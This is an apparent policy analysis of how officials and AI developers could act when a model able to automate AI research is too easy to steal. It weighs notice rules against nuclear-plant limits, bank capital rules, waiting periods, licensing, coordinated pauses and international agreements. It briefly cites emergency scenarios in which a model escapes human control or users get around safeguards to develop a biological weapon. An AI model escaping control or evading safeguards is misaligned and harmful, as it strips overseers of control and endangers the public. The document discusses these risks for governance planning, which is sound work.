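Financial officials responded fastest. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in Wall Street leaders and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses. The White House also set up a task force. In mid-April, the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing protections so they could use Mythos, but gave no date.

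CISA did much worse. On April 21 it still had no access to the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. In June, around the time Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, CISA was still only about to get access. Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders were also complaining privately about how little guidance they had on using the model.

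The briefing was still useful because banks could start making repairs before criminals had a comparable tool. But officials had the easier part, because Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model and was not asking them whether it should stop training or using it. They also knew that flawed software needed to be fixed, whereas officials who learned that a model could automate AI research would have no similar list of repairs.

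IFP calls the federal government "largely unprepared" for Mythos, despite more than a year of warnings that such abilities were coming. The delay at CISA supports that judgment. Anthropic also apparently couldn't fully control access to the model while officials were getting organized. The California bulletin cites reports from April that three people had accessed Mythos without permission through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic revoked their access.

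By June the government could move much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*), and the Commerce Department's letter restricting them came that Friday. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders.

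Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports a different explanation from a senior official, who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns about the model. Neither account suggests that officials waited for a finished technical assessment. They acted in three days partly because they no longer trusted the company. The same officials might act slowly against a company they liked, even if its model was more dangerous.

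### A timeline for Developer A

The table assumes that officials take Developer A seriously and that nobody sues. It compares a voluntary notice sent the day after the crossing with a quarterly summary under SB 53. The nine days come from the Australian case and the 30 days of model tests from the executive order. The other periods are guesses, and probably optimistic for agencies that have never done this.

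| Step | Time allowed | Notice sent March 2, 2027 | Summary sent June 30, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the right officials | 9 days | March 11 | July 9 |
| They arrange access and staff | 14 days | March 25 | July 23 |
| They finish testing the model | 30 days | April 24 | August 22 |
| They finish reviewing the security, alongside the tests | 60 days | May 24 | September 21 |
| They decide what to do | 30 days | June 23 | October 21 |
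| Developers B and C reach the threshold | | September 1 | September 1 |

The prompt notice leaves officials 70 days to carry out their decision before they have to deal with three companies, whereas with the summary they decide 50 days too late. Even with the prompt notice, the weights stay poorly protected for almost four months while officials study the problem.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after the Mythos preview. At that pace, Developer A could have a better model before officials finished deciding about the one in the notice. It would be better for their decision to cover the company's security in general, so that it still applied to the next model.

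Even if CAISI had enough staff to finish testing the model in 15 days instead of 30, officials would still decide on June 23, because the security review takes longer. More money for CAISI would be worth having for other reasons, but the shortage here is of people who can inspect a data center and think like a foreign intelligence service. Officials could save the most time if, before any notice arrives, they arranged access and agreed on who decides.

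### Exercises and emergency plans

Planning of that kind has begun, though mostly for other emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three scenarios: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Developer A fears the second scenario. An official who had worked through it beforehand would at least know which agencies to call.

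In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 people from government and industry to practice responding to a security incident involving AI, and it held a second exercise that September. It used the results to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which covers what companies should share about such incidents and how CISA would handle the information. Both exercises started from an attack or failure that had already happened. Responding to a developer's notice that a model works well but is too easy to steal would require different skills, such as deciding how much to disrupt a company before anything has gone wrong. CISA also lacked access to Mythos in April 2026, even though it had published the playbook.

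Games about the longer race between companies and countries are less directly useful, but they are relevant to Developers B and C. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Races tended to be destabilizing, and players struggled to align the interests of companies with those of their governments. Players may take risks that real officials would not, so this is weak evidence about any particular decision. It does suggest that an exercise for Developer A's case ought to include its rivals, because the hardest problem doesn't arise when the only players are Developer A and an agency.

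### Evaluators and employees inside the companies

Officials could also learn from outside evaluators who already work inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit that tests models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

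Bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company let them in, so the comparison is somewhat generous. Neither company's announcement makes the evaluators responsible for alerting a government, but they could still be very useful to one. By the time Developer A sent its notice, embedded evaluators might have spent months with the model and could tell officials within a day whether the company's claim was credible. Officials could then spend their time on the security review, which would require different experts. Evaluators could also notice a crossing that the company was reluctant to acknowledge.

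Whether officials could judge a notice and respond in time depends partly on employees feeling free to talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how they communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

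Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Companies need rules about secrets, and a spy would want the details of Developer A's weak security. But even if OpenAI was justified, the firings could discourage other employees, because those who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid discussing even what is allowed. OpenAI's agreement with METR the following month may reassure some of them, if it makes clear what staff can discuss.

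Employees might instead go straight to the authorities, because SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to outside evaluators. An employee at Developer A who had followed the OpenAI case could reasonably conclude that telling a prosecutor was safer than telling METR. The attorney general's office would then have a technical warning from one person and would have to find someone who could judge whether it was true.

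## Rules that tie a notice to a required action

Suppose Developer A sends officials a complete notice and hears nothing back. The officials may approve of its plans, or they may not have decided who should review the notice. Neither Google's notice clause nor the state reporting laws specify what silence means. Unless its own framework or another rule forbids it, Developer A can treat the silence as permission and keep using the model. When a developer does not have to wait for an answer, the decision stays with the company.

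### Whether a notice only shifts responsibility

A notice can shift responsibility without reducing risk. After Developer A sends one, a foreign intelligence service can steal its weights as easily as before. But the company's executives can tell their board that the government knows and has not objected, and employees who would have argued for stopping may assume that someone more senior is dealing with it. Officials would share the blame for a disaster they may have had no legal power to prevent, which gives them a reason to prefer vague notices or none.

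The usual reply is that only governments can bind Developers B and C, and only they can help defend against a foreign state with counterintelligence officers and classified knowledge of how its hackers work. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, added a democratic argument in September 2026, saying that governments must make the biggest decisions on AI rather than leave them to tech companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

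These are good reasons to let governments decide, but weaker reasons to accept a notice from a company that continues its work, because that company has not given up any decision.

The British government's guidance of October 2023 treated informing officials and holding back as separate duties. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with that guidance. It recommended that companies name a specific threshold for alerting authorities, and that other companies copy Anthropic's commitment to pause when safeguards were inadequate. A company that did both would be telling officials about a model it had already stopped developing, so the complaint about shifting responsibility would be weak. The complaint is much stronger when a notice replaces a halt, as it partly did in version 2 of Google's framework.

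In some industries, the law specifies in advance what an operator must do when a safeguard fails, so the operator has to act even if no official has read the notice.

### Operating limits at nuclear plants

Every license to run a US nuclear power plant includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may operate. The operator proposes them based on its safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes them part of the license. An AI company also proposes its own safety framework, but it can rewrite that framework without asking anyone.

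eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the current text of the regulation, defines a "limiting condition for operation" as the lowest level of performance that safe operation requires from a piece of equipment. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications already permit. A "safety limit", which is more serious, restricts a variable such as pressure to protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. An operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC, investigate the cause, and get the NRC's authorization before restarting.

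The shutdown must also meet deadlines. In one version of the NRC's standard specifications, the operator must start to act within one hour and reach three successive stages of shutdown within 7, 13 and 37 hours. These deadlines apply if the operator has not carried out the permitted remedy or if the specifications don't provide one, so a failure that nobody foresaw leads to a shutdown by default.

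eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for telling the NRC. An operator has one hour after declaring an emergency and four hours after it begins a shutdown that the specifications require. It has eight hours if the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or if the plant is in a condition that nobody has analyzed and that makes it significantly less safe. Nobody has to be hurt first. While the event continues, the operator must also report any plant behavior that it doesn't understand.

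The NRC wants these reports quickly because it may have to act at once to protect the public or need accurate information when people are worried. The reports go to an operations officer at its headquarters through a dedicated system, whereas OpenAI's warning about Medicare went to an inbox that someone checked once a day.

Under rules like these, Developer A would stop using its model within hours of the crossing, and officials would hear about it the same day. Officials could then take months to decide whether Developer A may restart the model. The delay would cost Developer A money, but the model would stay off in the meantime.

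Shutting down a reactor isn't always the safest choice. NRC's *Issue 59* examined what to do when equipment needed for a safe shutdown breaks. It compared the risk of a forced shutdown with the risk of continuing to operate, using records that included 39 losses of feedwater, the reactor's water supply, in 66 plant-years. AI companies make a similar argument when they warn that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, but there are no comparable records of AI companies pausing against which to test it.

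### Capital limits at banks

Since 1991, US law has required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank runs short of capital, which absorbs its losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund have to. The statute is on govinfo, the federal publishing service, and eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories* gives the current ratios for national banks. The table shows two of the main ratios. The leverage ratio compares capital with the bank's assets, while the risk-based ratio gives riskier assets more weight. A bank that falls below the minimum on any one measure counts as undercapitalized.

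| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | No payout to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | Same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth, new branches and new lines of business |
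| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 6% | At least one further step by the regulator, such as forcing a sale of shares or dismissing directors; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator justifies another course |

A bank with $100 billion in assets and $3.5 billion in capital would have a leverage ratio of about 3.5%. The bank would have to submit a plan, which the regulator could accept only if it rested on realistic assumptions and was likely to work. Until the regulator accepted a plan, the bank's total assets could not grow from one quarter to the next.

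At the lowest capital level, the regulator can avoid closing the bank only by documenting why another course would be better and getting the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. That decision expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank's capital is still at that level, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first got there, the regulator must appoint a receiver. A narrow exception applies if the bank is solvent, is following its plan, and has improving finances, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

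Bank regulators must also account for their own decisions. An official who lets a failing bank stay open has to write down why. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, normally $50 million, the agency's inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank, and the public can request the report. By contrast, an official who received Developer A's notice could ignore it without leaving any record.

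Suppose a similar law covered AI companies' security. Developer A would have to submit a plan by April 15, 2027, and the regulator would generally have to accept or reject it by June 14. Until then, the company could not increase the computing power it used for AI research. If the law put Developer A's gap in the lowest category, the regulator would have until May 30 to take control of the model or explain in writing why it had not.

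These deadlines suit a two-year repair better than the nuclear deadlines do, because a company can keep operating in a limited way while it fixes the problem. However, the model would stay in use, and its weights exposed, for up to three months before the regulator had to do anything drastic, compared with the 37 hours a reactor operator has.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Capital is easier to measure than a model's abilities, but capital ratios can still be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank reported ratios in the top category shortly before it failed in March 2023. Bank regulators can partly correct for this by treating an unsafe bank as one category lower, though they cannot move it to the lowest category this way.

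Some AI thresholds could have numbers too. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the hacking threshold when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The company would run quick tests each time effective compute doubled. METR offers this as an illustration rather than a recommended standard, but a regulator could check whether a model had reached such a threshold. Developer A's threshold, the ability to do its research staff's work, is much harder to turn into a test.

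Engineers and officials have also had decades to settle standards for reactors; the NRC's rule on technical specifications dates from 1968. AI has no agreed level of acceptable risk, and borrowing one from another industry isn't simple. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite a survey in which the highest tolerated frequency of accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years, depending on the industry and country. They tentatively suggested that range for Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold, but its ends differ by a factor of a million, so a regulator would still have to choose a level within it.

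For some AI risks, nobody yet knows what an adequate safeguard would be, whereas a plant operator with a broken pump knows what to replace it with. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on November 29, 2026 that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. Developer A is better off than most in this respect, because its problem is security and RAND's levels describe what it has to build.

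The NRC and the bank regulators employ inspectors who know the industry and have a legal right to enter and inspect. CAISI has a small staff and needs the developer's consent to inspect. More funding could fix this within a few years, but not by March 2027.

The comparison with reactors and banks is weakest on competition. When a reactor shuts down, the plant in the next state does not become more dangerous, and when a regulator closes a bank, its customers can move to a sounder one. But if Developer A stops, Developers B and C catch up. An American rule would address this if B and C were American, since each would have to stop at the same threshold, but it would not stop a developer in China.

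Shutting down a reactor and letting it cool makes it far less dangerous, but shutting down a model does not stop a spy from copying its weights. A required action for AI would therefore have to cover the weights, for example by making the company move them to isolated storage or delete them.

### A waiting period

The mildest way to tie a notice to an action is to make the developer wait. Anthropic is trying this voluntarily, with a 14-day wait before a new model does AI research, and Gould and Bostock modeled a 60-day version. US law already requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. A company with a new drug, by contrast, cannot sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Whether a developer can proceed when officials don't respond probably matters more than the length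 of the wait.

For Developer A, a 60-day wait starting on March 2 would end on May 1. On the timeline set out earlier, officials would have finished testing the model a week before that, but they would not decide what to do until June 23. They would need 113 days from March 2 to reach a decision, which is more than half of Developer A's six-month lead.

The 113-day delay matters less if Developers B and C face the same rule. Each would lose the same 113 days when it reached the threshold, so Developer A would still be six months ahead of them and would lose ground only to developers outside the law.

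But the wait does not by itself close a two-year gap in security. The weights are as easy to steal on day 113 as on day one, and if officials let the deadline pass, the company can resume with the same weak protections. A company could also postpone the wait by not concluding that its model had crossed the threshold. Starting the wait when a large training run ends would prevent that, but it would also delay many harmless models.

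### Approval of a safety case

A regulator could instead require the developer to show that its model is safe enough before going on. Anthropic makes a similar recommendation, that third parties should judge developers' safety arguments. METR's example framework already lets a company proceed with development, release or use only when the risk is "deemed acceptable". Under this rule, a regulator would make that judgment, and the developer could not proceed if the regulator did not respond.

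Developer A could not write a convincing safety case for ordinary use, because it has admitted that a state's hackers could get in. Officials would not have to spend 60 days proving that the security was bad. The model would probably stay off until March 2029, unless the company could make a safety case for a narrower use, such as by 40 employees on an isolated network.

Two years without its best model would be very expensive for Developer A, and the regulator would need many more experts than any government has now. An honest regulator might also have to refuse every developer. In the same letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. A regulator under political pressure would more likely start accepting weak arguments, and a weak approval is worse than none because it lets the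 company claim that the government agreed. Starting with security would avoid some of these problems, since hired hackers can test a security claim by trying to break in.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it starts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency for the most capable models to a US Senate committee in May 2023. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing with a power to block releases, and he later extended the proposal to training and internal use. Amodei describes political institutions as slow to respond to AI. Licensing partly avoids this delay because officials can set a license's conditions before they have to decide on any particular model.

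Licensing could change more for Developer A than the other domestic proposals would. Suppose its license required SL4 security before it trained any model it expected to automate AI research. When it settled its training plan on October 1, 2026, it would have had to postpone the run. No model would have crossed the threshold in March, and there would have been no weights to steal. METR's example framework has a similar rule for hacking, which requires SL3 security before the company develops a model that reaches the hacking threshold.

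This licensing system works only if companies can forecast what a model will be able to do. If Developer A had expected only a useful assistant, it would have received its license and run into the same problem in March. The system would also delay projects that turn out to be harmless and favor large companies that can afford the paperwork.

A more worrying problem is that officials might demand something in return for letting a developer proceed. Anthropic lost federal business when it refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. If it had needed a federal license to train its next model, refusing might have put it out of business. Published criteria and fast court review would limit such abuse, but officials who can stop dangerous models can probably also find a pretext to stop a model whose developer has displeased them.

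### Pauses that developers coordinate

Developers could also agree among themselves to stop at the same threshold. If every leading developer joined, this would answer Anthropic's collective-action argument, because no company would fall behind the others by stopping. The slowdown Amodei proposed in September, which rival chief executives welcomed, would not include such a stop.

If Developers A, B and C had agreed not to use any model that could automate AI research until they had SL4 security, Developer A would stop in March 2027 and the others in September. Each could resume once it had SL4 security, so they would race to finish their security work, as a government would want. The drawback is that medicine and other research would go up to two years without whatever such models could contribute.

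Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the court rejected this defense.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to keep prices high and newcomers out.

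A blanket antitrust exemption may not be necessary, though. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Federal officials used this during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. A narrow agreement on security at a single threshold would fit this model better than a general agreement to slow down. If a law required each company to stop, they would not need an agreement.

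Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. A pause would help preserve Anthropic's lead. Developer A would also have doubts, because it could not easily tell whether Developer B was still using a forbidden model internally. A fourth company that had not signed could overtake them all.

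### The Manchester Compact and other international agreements

A foreign developer could ignore any of these domestic rules, so the remaining proposal is an agreement between governments. On November 30, 2026, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which would be the priority of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

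The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

With these four guardrails in force, officials would probably get a better notice from Developer A, and independent experts could check it. But none of the guardrails commits a developer to stop when its safeguards fall short. The promise that people can "step in" comes closest, though it doesn't specify who would do so or when. The Seoul commitments of 2024 did include a promise to stop. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these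 could add thresholds and required actions.

The Manchester summit is also badly timed for Developer A. Burnham will host it in November 2027, according to Barker (2026) in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* That is eight months after Developer A's crossing and two months after its rivals catch up. G20 leaders' declarations are not legally binding, so each country would still have to pass its own laws after the summit.

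Britain is putting off its own AI legislation until after it has sought an international agreement, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is going ahead with a narrower cybersecurity bill that covers data centers and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. If Developer A kept its weights in a British data center, British officials might hear about the theft of May 20 by the next day, but the report would not oblige the company to stop anything.

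The main obstacle is the United States, where most of the leading developers are. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump also rejects global AI rules, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), although Britain is building an AI defense partnership with the United States. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that observers doubt the American and Chinese governments will find the will to rein in AI, and that the two governments worry about different dangers. Burnham also faces pressure from tech companies and a very tight timetable, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

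Burnham could go ahead with whichever countries are willing. Those countries could ban the sale of models that did not meet the standards, which would matter to any developer with customers there. A ban would matter much less for a model that Developer A keeps on its own servers in California.

If the United States and China agreed to stop their developers at the same threshold, Developer A could take its two years without losing its lead. It would still need to finish the security work, because the intelligence service most likely to steal its weights might belong to a government that signed. Each side would also need a way to detect a stolen model running in secret on the other's computers, which is much harder than counting missile silos from a satellite.
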